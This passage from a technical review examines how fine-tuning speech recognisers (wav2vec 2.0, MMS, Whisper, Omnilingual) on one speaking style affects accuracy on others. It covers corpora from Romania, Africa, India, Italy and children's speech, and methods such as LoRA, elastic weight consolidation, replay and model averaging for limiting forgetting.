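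Whisper large was already much better at Romanian and had less room to improve. Training on news raised its errors by 16% on films and 28% on children's stories, which Diaconu and colleagues attribute to mild overfitting.

Fine-tuning on news from Antena 1 also gave better results than fine-tuning on news from ProTV, although each channel supplied about half of the material. With Antena 1 alone, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 23.8% on podcasts and 62.3% on films, almost as good as with both channels. With ProTV alone, it had 30.6% and 69.6%. The channels may differ in how much unscripted talk they broadcast, but chance could also play a part. Whisper small had a WER of 30.6% on podcasts after one training run on ProTV, while a set of four runs averaged 22.9%. The single run and the average differed by only 0.2 points on ProTV's own news, so a run that is reliable for the training style can still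 be misleading for an unfamiliar one.

The podcasts are probably easier than ordinary conversation. All three models did better on them than on the audiobooks, both before and after news training, although errors usually rise with spontaneity. The researchers discarded segments with hesitations, overlapping speech or music, and prepared the podcasts the same way as the news. The audiobook material comes from a single Poirot novel, so the audiobook scores may reflect that recording more than the reading style. Whisper also generated the first draft of every transcript, which could slightly favour Whisper models even after human correction.

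A smaller experiment with Whisper small suggests that both the sound and the words of real news mattered. The researchers fine-tuned the model on either three hours of real news recordings or three hours of news transcripts read by synthetic voices. The real recordings lowered the WER on podcasts from 31.9% to 27.1%, while the synthetic ones raised it to 33.0%.

### African languages: describing pictures and reading aloud

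The Romanian training data consisted of broadcast news. *WAXAL* allows the opposite test, from spontaneous to read speech. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) worked with African universities and organisations to record people describing pictures in their own words, with nobody interrupting or replying. The collection has about 2,340 transcribed hours from 5,021 speakers in 19 languages.

In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on these recordings, including MMS and a newer self-supervised family described in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025). The Omnilingual models use wav2vec 2.0 and were trained on 4.3 million hours of audio in more than 1,600 languages. They come with either a CTC output layer or a decoder like that of a large language model.

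Fine-tuning on WAXAL greatly reduced errors on spontaneous speech. The average WER of a 300-million-parameter Omnilingual model with CTC fell from 68.2% to 35.0%. After fine-tuning, the version with a decoder reached 31.5%, a small MMS model reached 36.2%, and the supervised Whisper small reached 38.3%. The best model that covered all 19 languages without WAXAL training, a seven-billion-parameter Omnilingual model, had a WER of 52.3%.

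The researchers then tested the same models on FLEURS, a collection of Wikipedia sentences read aloud, in the six languages it shares with WAXAL. The average WER of the Omnilingual model with a decoder rose from 36.7% before fine-tuning to 42.0% afterwards. Only Amharic improved, from 23.1% to 22.3%. For Lingala and Fula, Olufemi and colleagues give results for this model in both styles:

| Language | Spontaneous, before | Spontaneous, after | Read, before | Read, after |
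|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 43.7% | 29.7% | 16.5% | 23.4% |
| Fula | 58.4% | 38.6% | 47.2% | 51.8% |

For Lingala, the average of the two styles improved from 30.1% to 26.6%, although errors on read speech rose by 42%.

#### The advantage of having trained on FLEURS

Style only partly explains the rise on FLEURS. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) reports that the main MMS recogniser was fine-tuned on five collections, including FLEURS. *Omnilingual ASR* also lists FLEURS among its labelled training data, whereas Olufemi and colleagues write only that the pretraining data "may include" it.

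A model can do better on FLEURS even if it has never processed a test recording, because it has learned from the same kind of encyclopaedic sentence, recorded in the same way and written with the same spelling conventions. Fine-tuning on picture descriptions can overwrite some of that knowledge, so the WER on FLEURS may rise even if the model's general ability to recognise read speech stays the same.

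Common Voice provides a second test on read sentences. After Diack and colleagues fine-tuned MMS on WAXAL, its WER on Common Voice fell from 53.5% to 48.5% in Amharic and from 38.6% to 34.7% in Oromo, but its WER on FLEURS rose in both languages. The Common Voice results suggest that training on spontaneous speech does not necessarily harm recognition of read speech, although they cover only two languages. Diack and colleagues call Common Voice new to MMS, but it was one of the five collections used to fine-tune the model. Those recordings may not have included Amharic or Oromo.

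#### Languages left out of fine-tuning

Matching the style did not make up for missing the language. Olufemi and colleagues chose seven languages and, for each, fine-tuned the Omnilingual model with a decoder on the other 18. Here are the average WERs on the language they had left out:

| Model | Average WER on the seven languages |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no WAXAL training | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the other 18 languages | 84.1% |
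| Larger model, given ten transcribed examples | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the language itself | 30.7% |

Training on the same style in other languages made the model worse in all seven cases, by 6 to 47 points. Olufemi and colleagues suggest that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, since Omnilingual had already learned something of every language in pretraining. Training on many languages at once does not by itself explain the decline, because a single model fine-tuned on all 19 languages was only about one point worse on average than 19 separate models.

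They repeated the test with supervised Whisper small on three languages it does not support, and its WERs were between 84% and 132%.

### Indian conversations: Monsoon and IndicWhisper

Picture descriptions lack the exchanges that make conversation difficult. To collect those exchanges for *MONSOON*, Banga, Dhir and colleagues (2026) paired contributors, usually strangers, gave them a topic and recorded each person on their own phone. Annotators then corrected machine-made transcripts in five rounds. The project has collected speech in 50 languages, and the paper analyses seven Indian languages with about 3,500 hours each.

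Its main comparison uses only supervised models. Banga and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium separately on each language and compared the resulting models with IndicWhisper, a model of the same size and design whose developers had fine-tuned it on about 10,700 hours of public recordings, largely read speech. The comparison excludes Kashmiri because IndicWhisper does not support it.

The Monsoon model and IndicWhisper had similar error rates on the Vistaar benchmarks, which are mostly read speech. The Monsoon model was ahead in Gujarati and Telugu, within one point of IndicWhisper in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali, and further behind in Tamil. On two benchmarks of spontaneous speech, the Monsoon model's error rate was below 17% in every language and IndicWhisper's was above 32%, with gaps of 20 to 44 points. Most of these scores are "semantic" WERs, for which a language model judges which differences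 preserve the spoken content, so they are not comparable with ordinary WERs.

The training data differed in more than style. IndicWhisper's 10,700 hours appear to be a total for all its languages, whereas Monsoon has about 3,500 hours for each. The training procedures also differed, and Monsoon's transcripts were checked more thoroughly. In a separate experiment, Banga and colleagues trained two Whisper models on 1,000 hours each from the same kind of conversations. One set had a single round of transcription and little filtering, while the other went through the full Monsoon process. The additional checking and selection lowered errors by 10% to 39%, on both read and spontaneous benchmarks.

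More hours and better transcripts should help on both styles, but the Monsoon model had a large advantage only on spontaneous speech, which supports an effect of style. However, IndicWhisper was trained on the same sources that supply the Vistaar tests, which could have hidden a general advantage of the Monsoon model. The 20 to 44 points are therefore an upper estimate of what style contributes.

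One of the spontaneous benchmarks, *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), also closely resembles the Monsoon recordings. It consists of two-person conversations on assigned topics, which contributors recorded remotely. Ten of the eleven people who wrote the Monsoon paper also worked on this benchmark. Banga and colleagues do not mention checking whether the two collections share speakers. IndicVoices, the other spontaneous benchmark, is a more independent test, and the gap on it was also at least 20 points in every language.

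Banga and colleagues tested one self-supervised model, which Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SraVaani 1.0*. Pulikodan and colleagues pretrained it on about 31,000 hours of spontaneous Indian speech, using a contrastive task like that of wav2vec 2.0. They then trained it to match recordings with the pictures people were describing, and fine-tuned it on transcripts from 24 public collections.

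Further fine-tuning on Monsoon lowered SraVaani's errors on IndicVoices by 13% to 28% in four languages. In Hindi, the only language with a full set of results, error rates on read benchmarks rose by at most 0.4 points, a much smaller loss than the African models had on FLEURS. SraVaani's earlier training included both spontaneous and read speech, so this fine-tuning changed its mix of styles less. The semantic scoring may also have missed some of the new errors.

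Adding conversational training data helped less on conversational speech than on read speech. When Banga and colleagues increased the Monsoon data for Whisper from 1,000 hours to the full 3,500 or so, errors fell by 11% to 14% on IndicVoices and by 21% to 25% on Vistaar. They do not explain the difference. It may be due to vocabulary, because their selection method favours segments with rare words, and written sentences may also contain many of these words.

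### Italian museum guides and the speed of speech

These large corpora mix thousands of speakers, so they do not show which properties of a style make it useful for training. *Toward Optimised Datasets to Fine-tune ASR Systems*, an Italian study by Schettino, Vitale and Vietti from November 2025, used about three hours of speech from each of three women who guide visitors around a former monastery in Naples. One improvises, with many fillers and drawn-out words, another speaks fast and rarely pauses, and the third has a more controlled, rhetorical style.

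They fine-tuned a supervised recogniser that could already transcribe Italian. In each experiment, they trained it on one guide, used a second to monitor training and tested it on the third.

| Guide in the training data | Guide in the test | WER before | WER after | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvising | Controlled | 39.8% | 13.6% | 26.2 | 66% |
| Fast | Improvising | 51.4% | 21.0% | 30.4 | 59% |
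| Controlled | Fast | 38.6% | 11.8% | 26.8 | 69% |

Schettino and colleagues conclude that both spontaneous and controlled speech can be good training data, as long as the speaker does not talk too fast. The results in the table do not establish this, because the training speaker and the test speaker always changed together. Training on the fast guide gave the smallest relative reduction but the largest one in points. It was also the only training set they tested on the improvising guide, whose speech was the hardest to recognise from the start.

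With three guides, there are six ways to train on one speaker and test on another, but the study ran only three. If the recogniser trained on the controlled guide had also done better on the improvising guide, the conclusion would be much stronger. Even then, each style would be represented by only one speaker.

There is better evidence on the speed of the test speech. Within each test set, faster utterances tended to have more errors and longer ones fewer. In Indian telephone conversations, however, Bhogale and colleagues found that IndicConformer, another recogniser, had an error rate of 24.8% at moderate speeds but about 27.5% for both the slowest and the fastest speech. Slow speech may contain more hesitation, so slowing down would not always make a speaker easier to transcribe.

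The Italian transcripts keep fillers such as "ehm" and mark drawn-out vowels. A recogniser that normally omits them would start with a high error rate, especially on the improvising guide. After 15 minutes of training, the average WER fell from 43% to 32%, and some of that improvement may have come from learning how to write these sounds.

### A matrix of training and test styles

A fair comparison needs one pretrained model, at least two training styles and at least two test styles. The MMS results from Diack and colleagues nearly meet these requirements. The table gives average WERs for the six languages that WAXAL and FLEURS share.

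| Fine-tuning data | Spontaneous test (WAXAL) | Read test (FLEURS) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly read speech | 41.5% | 36.5% |
| Spontaneous speech | 34.2% | 42.4% |

Diack and colleagues describe the recogniser in the upper row as fine-tuned on FLEURS. However, eleven of the twelve figures they give for it match their results for the released version of MMS, so it was probably trained on all five MMS collections.

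The useful comparisons run down the columns. Comparing 41.5% with 36.5% across a row would mix the effect of style with the difficulty of the two test sets, and *Omnilingual ASR* warns against comparing results from different benchmarks directly. Let $W_{rs}$ be the WER after training on read speech and testing on spontaneous speech, and name the other three cells in the same way. The average cost of a mismatch is then

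$$m = \frac{(W_{rs} - W_{ss}) + (W_{sr} - W_{rr})}{2} = \frac{7.3 + 5.9}{2} = 6.6 \text{ points}$$

Each difference compares two recognisers on the same test, so the difficulty of the test cancels out. If one training set is simply better, it raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount, so its advantage cancels out too. This assumes that the effects add up in points, which is only roughly true when error rates differ widely.

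The same calculation for each language shows how much the average conceals:

| Language | Gain on spontaneous speech from spontaneous training | Loss on read speech | Cost of mismatch, $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 16.5 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Amharic | 9.5 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Shona | 6.1 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| Fula | 13.8 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| Oromo | 2.5 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Lingala | −4.4 | 2.3 | −1.0 |

In Lingala, training on WAXAL made MMS worse even on WAXAL's own test. The result varied by about four points between training runs, so chance may explain the drop. But Olufemi and colleagues also found that the released MMS did slightly better on Lingala than any model they fine-tuned.

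Averages can mislead in other ways. After news training, the mean WER of Whisper large over the six Romanian tests fell from 13.8% to 13.0%, even though it rose on films and stories. On Common Voice, the reported average WER for MMS rose from 46.1% to 49.1% after WAXAL training, although it fell for both languages that were tested before and after. The second average also includes Dagbani, a difficult language that the released model cannot transcribe.

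#### What else has to match

The upper row of the matrix includes training on FLEURS, so the 6.6 points reflect both speaking style and familiarity with that collection. A better design would fine-tune one pretrained model separately on equal hours of read and spontaneous speech, then test the resulting recognisers on collections not used at any stage of training. This would require developers to publish their pretraining sources. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) uses "zero-shot" for MMS only to describe the procedure, since nobody outside the project can verify that related recordings were absent from pretraining.

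Speakers should not appear in both the training and test data. Diack and colleagues measured the effect of this overlap by splitting the data for 13 of their languages both with and without shared speakers. Without shared speakers, the WER of the fine-tuned MMS was 2.1 points higher, and the other two models showed similar increases. The test sentences should also be new, since repeated sentences distorted the German results far more than shared speakers distorted these.

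Transcribers also have to treat fillers the same way in every style. The Romanian project discards segments with hesitations, the Italian one writes them out, the Omnilingual project marks them with special tags, and *Voice of India* makes them optional in scoring. Suppose a conversational test has 1,000 words in its reference transcript, 50 of them fillers, and a read test has no fillers. A recogniser that omits fillers but transcribes everything else perfectly would have a WER of 5% on conversation and 0% on reading. Scoring the same output with and without fillers would show how much of a gap between styles comes from this convention.

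## Children's speech: fine-tuning that keeps more of the pretrained model

Several of the African models got worse at read speech after fine-tuning on spontaneous speech. An earlier study found similar losses with children. Lu, Shahin and Ahmed (2022), in *Improving Children's Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Self-supervised Adult Speech Representations*, started with the base version of wav2vec 2.0, which had learned only from adults reading audiobooks. They fine-tuned it separately on three collections of children's speech:

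- **MyST:** American children aged 8 to 10 talking to a virtual science tutor (112 hours).
- **OGI:** American children from kindergarten to grade 10 (51 hours). The researchers left out training recordings longer than 15 seconds to save memory, which removed all the spontaneous speech. The test set still has both scripted and spontaneous speech.
- **TLT:** Italian schoolchildren answering questions in a test of their English (29 hours).

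The comparison model was the same pretrained model fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks. None of the recognisers in the table used a language model.

| Fine-tuning data | WER, MyST | WER, OGI | WER, Italian learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult audiobooks | 31.9% | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| MyST | 19.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |
| OGI (scripted speech only) | 87.2% | 58.2% | 95.1% |
| Italian learners | 60.3% | 83.3% | 39.5% |
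| All three children's collections | 19.4% | 40.0% | 37.2% |
| Adult audiobooks, then all three | 17.5% | 34.8% | 38.2% |

Compared with fine-tuning on adult speech, fine-tuning on MyST cut errors on MyST by 40% but raised the WER on OGI by 3.9 points. The recogniser fine-tuned on OGI did no better on OGI than the one fine-tuned on adult speech, and much worse on the other two collections.

Separating the OGI test by speaking style explains that last result. On scripted speech, the OGI recogniser had a WER between 0.3% and 10.9%, depending on school grade. On spontaneous speech from the same collection, its WER was above 90% in every grade, 6 to 49 points higher than the adult recogniser's. Lu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on scripts with a limited vocabulary.

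These results do not prove that fine-tuning damaged the pretrained model. The adult recogniser was fine-tuned on almost nine times as much transcribed speech as the MyST one, so it may have learned more vocabulary and spelling. Fine-tuning on about 112 hours of audiobooks would have given a fairer comparison.

A second result fits the idea of damage from fine-tuning better. When the researchers halved the combined children's data, the WER on spontaneous OGI speech fell in every grade, by 2.5 to 6.8 points. But that data included the spontaneous speech in MyST, so it is unclear why using more of it would raise the WER. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

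These error rates are now dated. In *Selective Attention Merging for low resource tasks*, Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a WER of 8.69% on MyST with the supervised Whisper small. Lu and colleagues made their own test split, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

The output layer added for fine-tuning starts with random parameters, so the model's first outputs are mostly wrong. These large errors cause large corrections, which pass through the output layer into the pretrained layers. The pretrained layers then adapt to an output layer that is still changing, based only on the fine-tuning data.

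Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this in a simple linear model. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features, and an output layer $v$ turns the features into a prediction, $v^\top Bx$. If the correct answer is $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B = 2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

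The term in brackets is the error, which is usually large at the start. The final $x^\top$ limits the change in $B$ to directions that occur in the training inputs. If an input $u$ is at right angles to all of them, $x^\top u = 0$, so its features $Bu$ stay the same. The output layer adapts to the new features of the training inputs, so it no longer suits the unchanged features of inputs like $u$.

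A small example shows the effect. Suppose a model outputs $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, with $b_1$ and $b_2$ both at 1 after pretraining, and the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$. The output weight $v$ should be 1 but starts at 0.2. In every training example, $x_2$ is zero. Training $v$ alone raises it to 1, which gives the right answer for all inputs. Training all three weights together in very small steps ends with $b_1 \approx 1.26$ and $v \approx 0.79$. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training examples. But $b_2$ is still 1, so for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ the model gives 0.79 instead of 1.

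This suggests training the output layer first and then all layers together. Kumar and colleagues tested this two-stage method on image classifiers, using ten datasets in which the test images differed from the training images in source or style. Fine-tuning all layers from the start gave an average accuracy of 85% on familiar images and 59% on unfamiliar ones. Training only the output layer gave 83% and 66%. The two-stage method beat full fine-tuning by about one percentage point on familiar images and ten on unfamiliar ones.

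The theory assumes that the pretrained features already suit both kinds of input. When the pretrained image features were weaker, full fine-tuning could do better on unfamiliar images too.

How much of the children's results this explains is also uncertain. Baevski and colleagues' original wav2vec 2.0 procedure already trains only the output layer for the first 10,000 updates, and Lu and colleagues based their settings on it. If they kept that step, a random output layer is unlikely to be the main cause of their losses.

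### Continual learning during fine-tuning

Continual learning means training a model on something new without losing what it learned before. In *Less Forgetting for Better Generalization*, Zaiem, Parcollet and Essid (2024) applied three continual-learning methods to self-supervised speech models.

The first, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a layer's pretrained weights $W_0$ and trains a small correction:

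$$W = W_0 + PQ$$

$P$ and $Q$ are narrow matrices. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, $W_0$ has about a million weights. With a width of 16, which Zaiem and colleagues used, $P$ and $Q$ together have 32,768 weights, about 3% as many.

The second is elastic weight consolidation, the penalty on changes to important parameters that Qu and colleagues had used when teaching a recogniser unseen words. The loss becomes:

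$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the pretrained value of parameter $i$, $\theta_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ measures how sensitive the pretraining loss is to that parameter. With $\lambda = 50$, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if $F_i$ is 2, but only 0.005 if $F_i$ is 0.02.

The third is replay, which Zhu and colleagues had used during continued pretraining. After the first pass through the data, each training step has a 25% chance of also including the original self-supervised task on a batch of LibriSpeech audiobooks:

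$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}}(\text{new speech}) + r\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SSL}}(\text{old speech})$$

where $r$ is 1 in a quarter of the steps and 0 in the rest.

Zaiem and colleagues fine-tuned two models, XLSR-53 and the base version of data2vec, which was pretrained only on LibriSpeech. For English, they used ten hours of GigaSpeech, a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and online video, and for Danish, 50 hours of read speech from the NST collection. They tested each recogniser on speech from the collection used to fine-tune it and on Common Voice, using greedy decoding and averaging the results of three runs.

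| Fine-tuning method | data2vec, GigaSpeech | data2vec, Common Voice | XLSR-53, GigaSpeech | XLSR-53, Common Voice | XLSR-53, Danish NST | XLSR-53, Danish Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 26.9% | 53.4% | 28.9% | 60.7% | 11.0% | 30.4% |
| Convolutional layers frozen | 26.7% | 50.0% | 29.0% | 58.9% | 10.8% | 27.9% |
| Output layers first | 26.7% | 49.1% | 27.4% | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.9% |
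| LoRA | 25.7% | 50.8% | 26.7% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 25.6% | 50.1% | 27.2% | 51.1% | 10.4% | 24.4% |
| Replay of LibriSpeech | 26.1% | 48.4% | 27.5% | 54.0% | 9.3% | 23.6% |

All three methods beat full fine-tuning on every test in the table, usually by more on Common Voice than on the familiar collection. In Danish, replay lowered the WER by 23% on Common Voice and 15% on NST. Freezing the whole pretrained model was much worse, giving a WER of 33.4% on GigaSpeech with data2vec and no usable recogniser with XLSR-53.

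The Danish test changes the corpus, speakers and recording conditions, but both collections are read speech. The English test also changes the speaking style, from a varied mix to read sentences only. The researchers also tested on Scottish and Welsh accents and found similar benefits, but they did not train on read speech and test on conversation.

Zaiem and colleagues also checked whether the models that recognised speech better had forgotten less of their pretraining. They ran data2vec's original self-supervised task on the fine-tuned models and compared the losses. Training the output layers first gave about twice the loss of replay and six to seven times that of LoRA or elastic weight consolidation. They conclude that less forgetting goes with better recognition.

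The pattern is weaker on unfamiliar speech. On English Common Voice, training the output layers first gave a lower WER than LoRA or elastic weight consolidation, although it caused far more forgetting by this measure. Replay gave the lowest WER but also caused more forgetting than LoRA or elastic weight consolidation. Less forgetting of the pretraining task may help, but it does not reliably predict which recogniser will transfer best.

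The source of the replayed audio mattered too. Replaying LibriSpeech gave XLSR-53 a WER of 23.6% on Danish Common Voice, even though LibriSpeech is in English, while replaying the fine-tuning recordings gave 29.5%. With poorly chosen settings, replay and elastic weight consolidation did worse than full fine-tuning. LoRA was much less sensitive to its settings.

### Speech-FT: averaging the model before and after

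Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-FT*, reduce the changes during fine-tuning and then undo part of them afterwards. They freeze the convolutional layers throughout. For the first 10% of training steps, they train only the new output network, and then they train the Transformer as well. Finally, they combine the pretrained model $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\theta_1$, one parameter at a time:

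$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Suppose a parameter is 0.8 after pretraining and 1.2 after fine-tuning. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the value used throughout, the result is 0.8 + 0.25 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.9. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 would restore the pretrained model, and setting it to 1 would keep the fine-tuned one.

Averaging the two models' parameters nearly averaged their features as well, which does not always happen. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the combined model's features were close to a mixture of 78% pretrained and 22% fine-tuned features.

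Lin and colleagues then discarded the output network and trained a new one for each test, keeping the combined model frozen. The table gives results for the base version of HuBERT. The score for English tasks combines four tests, and higher is better. The "fine-tuned" column gives results for the model trained with frozen convolutional layers and early output-only training, but without the averaging.

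| Further training | Test | What changes | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Speech-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, untranscribed | Mandarin recognition, CER | Corpus | 24.9% | 23.5% | 24.2% |
| | English tasks, score | Language | 870 | 790 | 867 |
| Spanish, untranscribed | Spanish recognition, WER | Corpus | 35.4% | 30.4% | 32.9% |
| | English tasks, score | Language | 870 | 748 | 868 |
| Speech sounds in audiobooks | Speech sounds in audiobooks, error rate | Nothing | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
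| | Speaker identification, accuracy | Task and corpus | 81.9% | 75.6% | 82.0% |
| Transcribed talks | Audiobook recognition, WER | Corpus and style | 6.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

In Mandarin and Spanish, averaging kept about half of the improvement in the new language and avoided almost all of the loss in English. For speech sounds, averaging lowered accuracy somewhat on the training task but restored speaker identification.

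The last row comes closest to testing a new speaking style, because the model learned from talks and the test used audiobooks. However, HuBERT was pretrained on LibriSpeech audiobooks, and the new output network for this test also learned from LibriSpeech transcripts. The result therefore shows that averaging can preserve a speaking style from pretraining, but it doesn't show whether averaging prepares a recogniser for an unseen style.

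LoRA did less well in Lin and colleagues' experiments than in Zaiem and colleagues'. The combined score was 870 before fine-tuning on speech sounds from the TIMIT collection. Afterwards, it was 878 with Speech-FT, 862 with a penalty on changes to the weights, and 825 with LoRA. However, Zaiem and colleagues tested finished recognisers on other recordings, while Lin and colleagues tested frozen features, mostly on other tasks.

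The weight penalty also kept the parameters closer to their pretrained values than Speech-FT did, but it changed the features more. Limiting how much the weights change is therefore not enough to preserve what a model has learned.

A finished CTC recogniser also needs an output layer, which the pretrained model lacks, so there is nothing to average the fine-tuned output layer with. That layer was trained on features that averaging changes, so it would probably need some retraining.

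Supervised recognisers avoid this because they have an output layer from the start, but averaging does not always help them either. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on 875 hours of Turkish. The WER on FLEURS was 8.26% before fine-tuning, 8.34% afterwards and 8.32% with the best average of the two models. Fine-tuning had barely reduced accuracy on FLEURS, so averaging could recover little, and giving the original model more weight steadily raised errors on Turkish YouTube speech.

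Choosing $\alpha$ also requires suitable test data. In a Kazakh experiment with the same Whisper model, Gündüz used validation recordings from the two collections that supplied the training data. Fine-tuning lowered the WER on one of them, FLEURS, from 33.2% to 31.9%. It raised the WER on an independent collection from 57.4% to 58.6%, which a developer who relied on the two training collections would have missed.

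### Mix-fine-tune: alternating between two losses

Lei, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Mix-fine-tune*, adapted wav2vec models to air traffic control. They blend two recordings, $x_a$ and $x_b$, into one input and train the recogniser on both transcripts, $y_a$ and $y_b$. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the first recording, this kind of mixing can be written as

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b$$

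$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mix}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}}(\tilde{x}, y_a) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}}(\tilde{x}, y_b)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, the first transcript accounts for 70% of the weight in the loss. The blending is meant to make individual training recordings harder for the model to memorise. Training then alternates between this loss and wav2vec's contrastive loss, so the model continues to train on its pretraining task while it learns to transcribe.

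This resembles Zaiem and colleagues' replay of LibriSpeech, which preserves what the model learned from old audio. But if the contrastive steps in Mix-fine-tune use air traffic control recordings, they work more like continued pretraining and help the model learn the sound of the new domain.

Lei and colleagues report that the method efficiently adapts models pretrained on general speech to air traffic control speech, which differs from audiobooks in recording conditions, vocabulary and speaking style. But the models were also fine-tuned on air traffic control speech, so the result shows successful adaptation, not better performance on speech missing from both training stages.

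### The same fine-tuning with opposite effects

Some models do not lose accuracy on other styles after narrow fine-tuning. Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper and MMS with LoRA on the same 12.5 hours of crowd-sourced Kazakh, which was mostly read speech. The table shows the change in WER on test data from five other parts of the same corpus.

| Test speech | Whisper (supervised) | MMS (self-supervised) |
|---|---|---|
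| Parliament | −10.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Television news | +1.8 | −4.4 |
| Radio | +3.6 | −3.4 |
| Talk shows | +6.6 | −1.5 |
| Podcasts | +6.7 | −2.9 |
| All five | +2.2 | −3.5 |

Whisper improved on formal speech and got worse on everything else, especially spontaneous speech. MMS improved on all five, though least on talk shows and podcasts. Two further training runs of each model gave nearly the same overall changes.

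Gündüz suggests that Whisper's decoder adapts too closely to the wording of the training transcripts, while MMS uses CTC and has no decoder. But the models also differ in pretraining, size and starting accuracy. CTC alone does not prevent the problem, since Lu and colleagues' OGI recogniser used it and still failed on spontaneous speech. MMS also had the advantage of a trained output layer, because its developers had already fine-tuned it for recognition. LoRA limited how far MMS's other layers could change, but there was no full fine-tuning run for comparison.

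### Voices and styles missing from pretraining

Freezing, penalties, replay of old audio and averaging can only preserve what a model learned in pretraining. If a model was pretrained only on adults reading aloud, moving its parameters back towards their pretrained values restores features for adult reading. The model has to learn about children's speech from the fine-tuning data, and applying these methods strongly may make that harder.

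More varied fine-tuning data is one source of new knowledge. When Lu and colleagues combined the three children's collections, their WER on OGI fell to 40.0%, a much larger improvement than most of the preservation methods achieved in their own tests.

Merging several fine-tuned models can have a similar effect. Carvalho, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned the supervised Whisper large-v3 separately on ten collections of European Portuguese. They calculated how each model's weights had changed, kept the main components of each change, reduced the overlap between them and added the result to the original model. Two of the test sets were collections of children's speech, although none of the ten training collections was.

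| Model | WER, ten familiar collections | WER, children aged 3–6 | WER, children aged 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 15.6% | 42.3% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned on all ten together | 8.5% | 25.3% | 4.4% |
| Ten models merged | 9.4% | 20.6% | 4.0% |

Merging made results almost a point worse on familiar speech but nearly five points better on the youngest children's speech. These tests change both the speakers' age and the corpus. Whisper had also already been trained on a very broad collection, so a model pretrained only on audiobooks might benefit less from merging.

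Young children's speech remains difficult to recognize even when the fine-tuning data includes children's speech. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the best WER on spontaneous speech from kindergarten children was 75.6%. They recommend including untranscribed speech from young children in pretraining. *BabyHuBERT* (2025) recommends the same, arguing that models pretrained on clean adult speech still rely on features learned from it after fine-tuning. Continued pretraining, as used for colloquial Finnish, would be one way to train an existing model on such recordings.

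The benefit of pretraining depends on more than the speakers' age. In *BabAR*, a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on English home recordings of young children had an error rate of 54.8% in recognising children's speech sounds, compared with 57.5% for one pretrained on English adult speech. A model pretrained on multilingual adult speech did better than both, at 52.2%.
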